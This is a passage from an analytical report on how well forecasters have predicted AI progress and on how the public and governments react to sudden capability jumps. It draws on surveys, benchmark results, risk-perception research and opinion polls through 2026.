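| 99th percentile | 124 | 158 |

The median barely moves because most of the probability still lies around 115. The mean rises by 3 points, a tenth of the 30-point gap between the scenarios. The 95th percentile rises to 145 because the jump scenario has a 10% probability, and half of that, 5%, lies above 145.

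Even the 95th percentile can miss a jump that has less than a 5% chance of happening. If the chance were 4%, the 95th percentile would be only 124, and a reader would see nothing odd. It is safer to state the probability of the jump outright.

A median taken across several people can hide a jump in the same way. If three forecasters out of ten expect a jump and seven don't, the group's median falls among the seven. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, gives an idea of how much a median can hide. It found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

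### Asking experts and superforecasters

*Superforecasters* are people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked ten of them, and eight experts in AI or AI forecasting, whether AI would greatly speed up its own development.

For the main question, participants gave the probability that *effective compute* would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

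The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had outdone human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Most of the disagreement about acceleration would therefore disappear if AI reached that level. If AI beat people at the day-long tasks in a test called RE-Bench, little would change, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

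The two groups remained far apart on the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher figures when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use, while superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to get in the way.

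Replacing a few of the 18 participants could have changed these medians a good deal, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, and some seem to have understood the acceleration question differently from others.

### How past forecasts turned out

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group offered prizes for forecasts of AI's scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Professional forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported that the score in June 2022 was 50.3%. The result came out on the day of the deadline, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the forecasts look much better. Even so, progress that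 the forecasters had expected to take four years took one.

The forecasters' ranges were too narrow as well. One of them, Eli Lifland, said he would probably have given more weight to high scores if the contest site had accepted mixture forecasts, but that 50.3% would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, forecasters expected 57% and the result was about 68%. But AI improved more slowly than they expected at recognising images altered to fool it.

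Steinhardt then registered his own predictions for the following year, as he described in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to his median.

A larger contest in 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters also gave a 9.3% chance to the result that AI achieved on MATH, 7.2% to its result on MMLU, and 20.1% to its result on a reading test called QuALITY.

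An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so one such miss proves little. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But general progress in AI raised all four, which makes this more like one large surprise than four separate ones. For the same reason, a forecaster who treats each benchmark separately will understate the chance that they all rise quickly at once.

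By the end of 2024 forecasters had more data and had seen reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people with the results a year later. Most of them were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
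| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks extraordinary, but participants had some help because OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3 soon after the survey opened. On Cybench, some participants guessed low because they thought companies would be reluctant to report strong hacking skills. The revenue figure given to participants was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that a current one would still have led to a forecast of at most about $19 billion.

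Forecasts can also become outdated quickly. In late 2025, the median expert on the longitudinal panel expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the test had only 15 problems, so solving a few more can look like years of progress. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved three between them, with no single model solving more than one.

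In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey of 421 forecasters, published her predictions for the year. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she went a little higher in case the faster recent pace continued. Her 20th and 80th percentiles are each about 0.7 doublings from the median, so this looks like a trend forecast with ordinary error. Any jump she allowed for was above her 80th percentile.

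In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. That is 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5, or more than four and a half months of progress even at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.5 months. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. But one more doubling would reach Cotra's median, with ten months left in the year. She wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative and raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. She had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by then. Other forecasters had told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right.

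### Which way the errors lean

Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances those leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

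Some AI company leaders expected faster progress than occurred. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) reports that Elon Musk had expected chatbots to become smarter than people in 2025, Sam Altman had expected fully autonomous AI workers, and Dario Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of all code. None of this had happened by mid-January 2026. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, also predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, put measured progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

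Forecasters often overestimate progress on measures other than benchmarks. A report on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives its author's personal view that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Participants in the 2022 contest were too hopeful about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The difference may arise because benchmarks are fixed targets that software can approach quickly, while industrial equipment takes years to build. AI revenue doesn't fit this explanation, though, since forecasters expected only about half of what the companies earned.

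Raising every AI forecast to make up for past errors would be risky too. Cotra overestimated almost every benchmark for 2025, and then her time-horizon forecast for 2026 proved too low. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation lowered the odds of early automation because unusually fast progress had not arrived. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the researcher raised those odds after Claude Opus 4.6 beat expectations. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had already performed well above expectations, but that alone was only a small reason to update, since some models are bound to be fairly large jumps.

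## Why a surprise can alarm people more than steady growth

People who expected a result have little reason to react when it arrives. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi turned this idea into a measurement in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2009). They defined the surprise in an observation as the amount by which it changes the observer's beliefs. If a forecaster is unsure which of two scenarios is true, and then learns the answer for certain, this comes to

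surprise in bits = log₂(1 ÷ probability the forecaster gave to the true scenario)

If the forecaster had put 90% on the trend continuing and 10% on a jump, a continued trend would carry 0.15 bits of surprise and a jump would carry 3.3 bits, about 22 times as much. Someone who thought the two equally likely would get one bit either way, so the same event can surprise one person much more than another.

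An observation can also be unusual without being surprising in this sense. Television static never shows the same picture twice, but viewers soon stop learning anything from it. Itti and Baldi recorded people's eye movements as they watched video clips and used a computer model to estimate how surprising each part of the picture was. Viewers made 72% of their gaze shifts toward places the model rated more surprising than average, and the figure rose to 84% for places that every viewer chose at the same moment. This is good evidence about where people look from one second to the next, but only an analogy for how a country reacts to a new AI model.

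Spaceflight is a looser example, over a longer timescale. Hundreds of millions of people watched the first Moon landing in July 1969. Nine months later, no American network carried the Apollo 13 crew's television broadcast live. A third landing would have been about as hard as the first, but people had come to expect success. Minutes after the broadcast ended, an oxygen tank exploded, and the mission became world news.

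### Steady growth that keeps surprising people

A metric that keeps following its past trend can still surprise people who misjudge that trend. In classic experiments in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to continue the growth by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it. Psychologists call this underestimation *exponential growth bias*.

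Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar gave an example that readers can try in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. What will it be five years after that? The answer is about 22,000, because the index multiplies by about 2.7 every year.

Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that a simple formula described people's answers well. If the true yearly multiplier is e^b, people extrapolate as if it were

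perceived multiplier = α × e^(β × b)

where α varies from person to person and is often close to 1. A β of 1 would mean that people took full account of the growth rate. For most participants β was about 0.2 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs. With α at exactly 1, someone who saw the index as numbers would therefore predict about 400, and someone who saw it as a graph about 180. A straight line through the last two values would reach 613. So although writers often say that people "think in straight lines", some of these guesses are lower than a straight line would give.

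*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reported that more data did not improve people's predictions of exponential growth. Inverting the series so that it fell, for example by replacing the price of petrol with the number of litres a dollar buys, helped a good deal. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series, about a quarter of those who predicted later values got them right, and the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65. This is probably because the answer to a falling series has to lie between the last number and zero, which leaves much less room for error.

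Later experiments with designs that differed from the 1975 one found the same bias. In Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), 521 people extended trends on scatterplots. They were accurate with straight lines but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, whether they pointed to the next value or named a number. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested 122 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, when exponential growth was constantly in the news. They still underestimated it badly, most of all in charts of an epidemic's later stages.

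Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, tested how people judge growth during a real event. They asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. The participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

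The size of the surprise depends on how often a person looks. For example, an AI time horizon might start at one hour and double every six months. An observer checks it at the start and again some time later, draws a straight line through the two results, and checks a third time after the same interval.

| Time between looks | First two results | Straight-line expectation | Third result | Result ÷ expectation |
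|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 and 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 1 and 4 hours | 7 hours | 16 hours | 2.3 |
| 2 years | 1 and 16 hours | 31 hours | 256 hours | 8.3 |

The time horizon is exactly on trend in every row, but someone who checks every two years finds a result eight times larger than expected and may reasonably feel that something dramatic has just happened. Even someone who checks every six months and draws a new line each time will be wrong by a factor of 1.3 at every check.

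This bias applies only to quantities that multiply. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in roughly a straight line, so people who extend that line predict it well. Expecting growth to slow is also often sensible, since epidemics eventually run out of people to infect and markets run out of customers. *Intuition and exponential growth* lists the adoption of new technologies among the processes that can grow exponentially, at least for a time. However, the experiments described here used abstract numbers or epidemics. It is plausible that the bias explains public surprise at AI, but none of them tested this.

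### Why only some surprises are frightening

Surprise alone doesn't cause alarm. The argon flash was a huge jump but frightened nobody, and the 1987 superconductor caused more excitement than fear. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied what makes a hazard worrying, and their results help explain why only some surprises alarm people.

In the late 1970s, researchers asked students, members of two civic organisations and a group of experts to rate thirty activities and technologies on nine characteristics. These included how new each risk was, whether people took it voluntarily, how well science understood it, and how much people dreaded it. The four groups' average ratings were quite similar. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic.

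A larger study covered 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. Ratings of many characteristics rose and fell together, so the researchers used *factor analysis* to find a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the pattern. Slovic described the two main ones in *Perception of risk* (1987). *Dread risk* combines lack of control, dread, potential for catastrophe, deadly consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that people judge to be new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science, and slow to show their harm.

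The higher a hazard scored on the dread factor, the riskier the public thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Newness belonged to the other factor, which was less closely related to either. Experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths a year more closely. If the same holds for AI, an unexpected advance would attract attention because it is new, but people would demand regulation mainly if they could imagine it causing an uncontrollable disaster.

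This finding calls for caution because the study compared averages for whole categories of hazard, such as nuclear power or pesticides, and a pattern among averages can be much stronger than the pattern among individuals. The participants also rated ongoing hazards rather than sudden events.

An event can alarm people because of its *signal value*, which is how much it seems to reveal about future danger. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) contrasts a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor. The wreck may kill many people but cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains and don't conclude that railways have become more dangerous. The reactor accident may kill nobody and still cause great concern if people take it to mean that the operators don't understand or control the technology.

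In 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released radiation that Kasperson and colleagues thought unlikely to kill anyone. But the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation, reduced the use of reactors worldwide and may have increased concern about other complex technologies, including genetic engineering.

An event can have high signal value before it does any harm. One of the paper's examples is a report that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which suggested that a new and possibly catastrophic risk had appeared. Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview may have had the same effect. A company was declining to sell its best product because of what the product could do, which is alarming regardless of how far the model was ahead of its trend. Slovic's ratings are decades older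 than such models, so this too is an inference from other hazards.

### How a signal grows or fades on its way to the public

Few people witness a reactor accident or test an AI model's hacking skills themselves, so most hear about these things from someone who heard from someone else. Kasperson and colleagues compare this chain to a stereo receiver, which can strengthen, weaken or filter a signal. They call each link a *station* and name seven: scientists who assess the risk, institutions that manage it, news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, personal networks, and public agencies.

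Information about a risk can be filtered as early as the assessment itself. In 1984 the public was intensely concerned about chemicals in American food and groundwater. The Environmental Protection Agency therefore concentrated on those two routes when it assessed the pesticide EDB, although it knew that leaded petrol also released significant amounts of EDB into the air. Journalists, politicians and the public heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but not about the air.

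At the next stations, people's reactions depend heavily on who is speaking. They may find a group of Nobel laureates more credible than a nuclear industry press release with the same content. Activist organisations and opinion leaders connect the risk to wider political disputes, and once two sides have formed, new information rarely changes their minds. People check their reactions with friends and colleagues, who often share their views, so a conversation can spread a rumour as easily as stop it. Public agencies can make things worse while trying to reassure people. If a regulator says that a contaminant is less risky than other everyday risks, listeners may conclude that the regulator doesn't care about the people the contaminant will harm.

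Heavy news coverage can increase alarm even when it is accurate and balanced, because repeated stories push other problems aside and remind people of earlier accidents. Dramatic details can also increase alarm. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days frightened people around the world. Public disagreement between experts tends to add to the worry, because it makes it seem that nobody really understands the hazard. If that is right, the argument over whether Mythos Preview was overhyped may have made some people more anxious, even though one side was trying to reassure them.

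The reaction then has wider effects of its own. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of one contaminated cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of that kind of cheese, from all producers, then fell by more than 25%.

Kasperson and colleagues called their work a "fledgling conceptual framework". It is much easier to apply to past events than to use for predictions, because one can always look back and find a station that strengthened or weakened the signal. In 1992 Ortwin Renn and others, including several of the original team, tested parts of the framework by analysing 128 hazard events. They found that public perceptions depended more on how many people an event had exposed to the hazard than on how many it had injured or killed.

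In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier tested how information about a risk changes as people pass it on. They had chains of ten people relay information about a controversial antibacterial chemical from one person to the next. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different between chains. People's sense of the danger survived better than the facts, because they reshaped the message to fit what they already believed. In computer simulations of the same process, small initial biases grew more extreme. This is fairly strong evidence that conversation can amplify the perceived risk, but the study concerned a chemical and did not compare a sudden event with a gradual one.

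### Attention, worry and support for action

The best evidence that surprise alarms people more than steady growth may be how calmly they live with familiar dangers. People tend to fear plane crashes more than heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more people, but one at a time, according to Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*. In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues listed smoking, household radon and driving without a seat belt among serious risks that aroused little public interest. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of surprise, though, because smoking and driving are also voluntary and familiar, and a plane crash is unusually easy to picture.

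Experience can reduce worry as well as attention. Driving every day without an accident reassures people, while living through a tornado tends to make them more afraid of tornadoes. It is unclear whether using AI is more like driving or living through a tornado. Even after the rapid progress of 2025, hardly any Americans named technology as the country's top problem. People may have grown used to repeated advances, but it is equally possible that most never noticed them.

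Even intense public attention does not guarantee support for action. Lammers and colleagues note that in late March 2020, when US coronavirus infections had risen from a few dozen to 200,000 within a month, one in four Americans still opposed social distancing.

The same researchers also found that people's support for social distancing can grow without any new event. In one experiment, they told all the participants how many Americans had the virus and that the number was doubling every three days. Half then guessed the number 15 days ahead directly. The other half first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart. The second group's final guesses were 173% higher, and they were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same facts, so the difference came from working through the doublings. In another experiment, three sentences explaining that people often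 mistake this kind of growth for a steady increase had a similar effect on support.

So steady growth can persuade people to support drastic measures if they can see where it leads. But these participants were already living through the early weeks of a pandemic, and the researchers measured their opinions only once, right after the exercise. Earlier studies had mostly found exponential growth bias very hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suspect that their instructions worked because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. That was not true of AI for most people before 2026.

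## What polls and experiments show about public concern

Researchers study how people react to sudden jumps in AI capability in two main ways. In experiments, they warn some people that a jump is coming and compare them with people who got no warning. In polls, they ask the same question before and after a real event. Experiments can establish cause and effect, but usually only for the few minutes after people read a text. Polls cover real events and long periods, but researchers can rarely tell from them why opinion changed.

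Polls and experiments measure four things that don't always change together. *Awareness* is how much people know or have heard about AI. *Worry* is how much harm they expect from it. *Issue priority* is how high they rank AI among the problems the government should work on. *Support for rules* is how much regulation they want. Someone can worry a lot about AI and still rank it far below food prices as a problem for the government.

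### Warning people in an experiment

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about "transformative AI", which could replace workers in a wide range of jobs. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three read that experts expected this AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and that it threatened software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses, among others. The control group got no date. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as job retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

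Participants who read that sudden change would come sooner, even in two years, were generally no more concerned about job loss and no more supportive of the policies in the experiment, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those participants were slightly more worried than the control group but no more supportive of government action.

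Oddly, the only individual group with a significant rise in worry was the one that read about 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. That is plausible, since people have little reason to worry about a forecast they don't believe, but the result could also be due to chance. With about 610 people in each group, the difference between two groups on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of up to 5.6 percentage points, so an effect of three or four points could easily be significant in one group but not in another.

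Menon and Zhang concluded that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn". They acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts, and that a single survey can't follow changes over time. The experiment also measured how people responded to forecasts, without showing them AI doing anything new, so it didn't test their response to a sudden jump in capability. ChatGPT had already been out for more than a year, so many people in the control group had probably heard similar warnings.

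### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The release increased the technology's visibility more than its capability, because OpenAI had already been selling software developers access to similar models. Any reaction to it is therefore better evidence of how people respond to visibility than of how they respond to the size of an advance.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 524 local elected officials in the United States surveyed in spring 2022 with those of 504 officials asked the same questions in May and June 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose by 25 points among Republicans, to 68%, and by 9 points among Democrats, to 84%. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

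The change in support is about three times its margin of error, so it is very unlikely to be a fluke of sampling. That doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it. For any comparison of this kind,

measured change = effect of the event + effect of everything else that happened + sampling error

and a great deal else happened that year. GPT-4, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Bard also came out between the two surveys, and Hatz and colleagues say that they cannot rule out other influences.

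Opinion may also have already been changing. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, cite a survey in which American support for regulating AI rose from 57% to 66% between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If officials' opinions had been changing at the same rate, about 5 points of their 18-point change would have happened anyway. Researchers would normally check this by looking at similar people whom the event did not reach, but there were hardly any because ChatGPT became available across the country on the same day.

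The Pew Research Center has a longer series. It asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share who were more concerned:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
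| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, Pew found concern about AI only one point higher than in 2021. Over the next eight months, concern rose 14 points. By August 2023, many more people had tried a chatbot, news coverage had grown, and some prominent AI researchers had publicly warned of catastrophe. The release may have started all of this, but the polls can't show whether concern rose because people used chatbots or because they heard about them.

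Answers to other questions changed much less. In January 2023, 73% of Americans thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and Dreksler and colleagues note that this was about the same as in April 2015.

Few pollsters have asked the same question for long enough to settle such matters. Our World in Data, a research site that tracks global trends, calls long-run comparable data on AI opinion rare. Even surveys by the same researcher can be hard to compare. Jason Jeffrey Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, asked Americans every week from 2020 to 2022 whether they opposed or supported the development of AI. In April 2022 the average was 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly in favour. When Jones started a new series in April 2024, average support was half a point higher on an equivalent scale, which seems to contradict Pew. But the new series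 asks whether people agree with a statement in favour of AI, and people tend to agree with statements put to them in surveys. Jones had also stopped the first series seven months before ChatGPT came out.

### Faster progress without more worry

Public concern about AI did not rise soon after reasoning models sped up AI progress in late 2024, which suggests that concern does not closely follow capability. Pew's figure for concern among all adults fell by one point between 2024 and 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

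Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, dates the change of mood more precisely by surveying 11 people a day and scoring their support for further AI development from −3 to +3. Jones found that support rose by about 0.4 points a year until April 2025 and has since fallen by about 1 point a year. The date could be wrong by more than a month in either direction, and Jones labels the analysis speculative, but the downturn seems to have begun about half a year after AI progress sped up.

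That could be a delayed reaction, but politics could also explain it. Republicans became more supportive of AI than Democrats in December 2024, the month after they won the presidency and both houses of Congress. The odds that someone mentioned water or electricity as a reason for their view rose more than sixfold each year, which suggests that some of the new opposition was about data centres rather than what the models could do.

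National averages can also hide changes that cancel out. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI in Pew's polls rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, while the overall figure stayed the same. Young people's worry is at least partly about work. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

### The months around Mythos

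The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 seems to have alarmed the public much less than it alarmed governments. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 March, about a week before the announcement, found that a slight majority already said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Few polls measure surprise this directly. In a second Quinnipiac poll, published under the same title on 30 September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Concern could have risen and fallen between the two polls, but any lasting effect on this question was small.

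Jones's daily series covers the Mythos announcement. Average support in May 2026 was 0.46, still slightly positive. But the series could easily miss a reaction because it surveys only 11 people a day. The published comparison of men and women implies that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the difference between two months has a margin of error of about 0.25 points, as much as support had been falling every three months. The existing decline could also be mistaken for a reaction. Support was falling by about 0.16 points every two months, so very large polls in March and May would have found a drop even if nobody had heard of Mythos.

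Combining different pollsters' results is riskier still. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59% of voters said AI was moving too quickly. The figure was 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026) and 64% in a late September poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The 12-point rise and partial fall are weak evidence of a Mythos effect because the three organisations used different samples and questions. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

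The priority people give to AI did rise sharply, but later. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research asked people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who chose AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. Only 4 points of that rise came in the eight months that included the Mythos announcement, and the other 10 came in the next two.

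That autumn, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, President Trump was resisting one, and data centres had become an issue in major election races (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). These events seem a more likely explanation for the rise than a model announced in April, though news of what the models could do may have prompted some of the calls for a slowdown.

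Worry about one's own job was also rising. In Saad (2026), *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Gallup reports that the share of workers who think technology could make their job obsolete rose by seven points in a year. Set side by side, the different kinds of answer have changed by very different amounts:

| Measure | Source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness: feel somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI | Gallup | 64% (2024) | 70% (2026) |
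| Worry: more concerned than excited | McClain and Park | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Worry: technology could make own job obsolete | Saad | 20% (2025) | 27% (September 2026) |
| Issue priority: AI among top five | Navigator Research | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October 2026) |
| Support for rules: want more AI regulation | Navigator Research | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |

Support for rules was already high, so it had much less room to grow than the priority people give AI, which is still fairly low. In September, 86% of Americans in the Quinnipiac University poll favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In October, three times as many people chose inflation as chose AI. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

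How pollsters ask about priorities also greatly affects the results. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's top problem at the end of 2025 was less than a tenth of the share who put AI in their top five.

Nearly all these figures are American. Gallup surveyed 37 countries and found that optimism about AI outweighed concern across them, though worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). So a jump in capability that worries Americans may well please people elsewhere.

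### Little response or a slow one

These results may mean that public opinion barely responds to jumps in capability. The experiment with timelines hardly changed people's views on policy, Pew's national figure has stayed within two points since 2023, and Quinnipiac University found about the same expectation of harm before and after Mythos.

People may also respond slowly, and more to what they experience than to what they read. Worry rose in the months after the release of ChatGPT, which anyone could try, but did not clearly change after the announcement of Mythos Preview, which most people could not try. An experiment by Anelli and colleagues, which showed workers videos of language models doing the most common core task in their own occupation, also points this way. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected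 workers' support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The timelines that Menon and Zhang used had no such effect on policy views, perhaps because a general forecast is easier to dismiss than a video of a machine doing your job.

In the October poll by Navigator Research, frequent users of AI were more hopeful than anxious, by 40% to 26%. Among people who rarely or never used it, 58% were more anxious and 11% more hopeful. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so this doesn't show that using it reassures them, but it does count against the idea that people become worried just by trying it. Frequent users also wanted rules almost as much as everyone else did, with 62% in favour of more regulation. Whether people expect AI to affect their own lives seems to matter more, and until recently many did not expect it to. In May 2023, 64% of British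 adults expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, but only 14% were worried about their current job.

Worry about AI has clearly grown among young adults and workers, which fits a slow public response better than no response. The polls are much weaker evidence that experience with AI caused this growth. Politicians and company leaders may have changed more minds in the autumn of 2026 than any AI model did. Views of AI also now differ by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

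A better test would be to recruit a large panel some months before a major AI release and divide it at random into three groups. One group would get free access to the new model and use it on tasks from their own jobs. Another would read an accurate description of what the model can do, and a control group would get neither. Researchers would ask everyone the same questions about awareness, worry, priority and rules each month, starting before the release and continuing for at least a year. The answers from before the release would show any trend already under way.

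Researchers should also record what people do. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed one.

The panel would need about 4,400 people in each group, seven times as many as Menon and Zhang had, for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups in a single survey. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would reduce that number somewhat. Some of the control group would try the model too, which would make any effect of access look smaller than it was.

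If opinion barely responds to jumps, the three groups should still hold similar views after a year, and those views should have changed little. If experience matters most, the views of people with access should gradually diverge from those of the other two groups. If people mainly follow politicians and the news, views in all three groups should shift together, probably around the time of an election campaign.

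## How a jump reaches the government agenda: Sputnik and the missile gap

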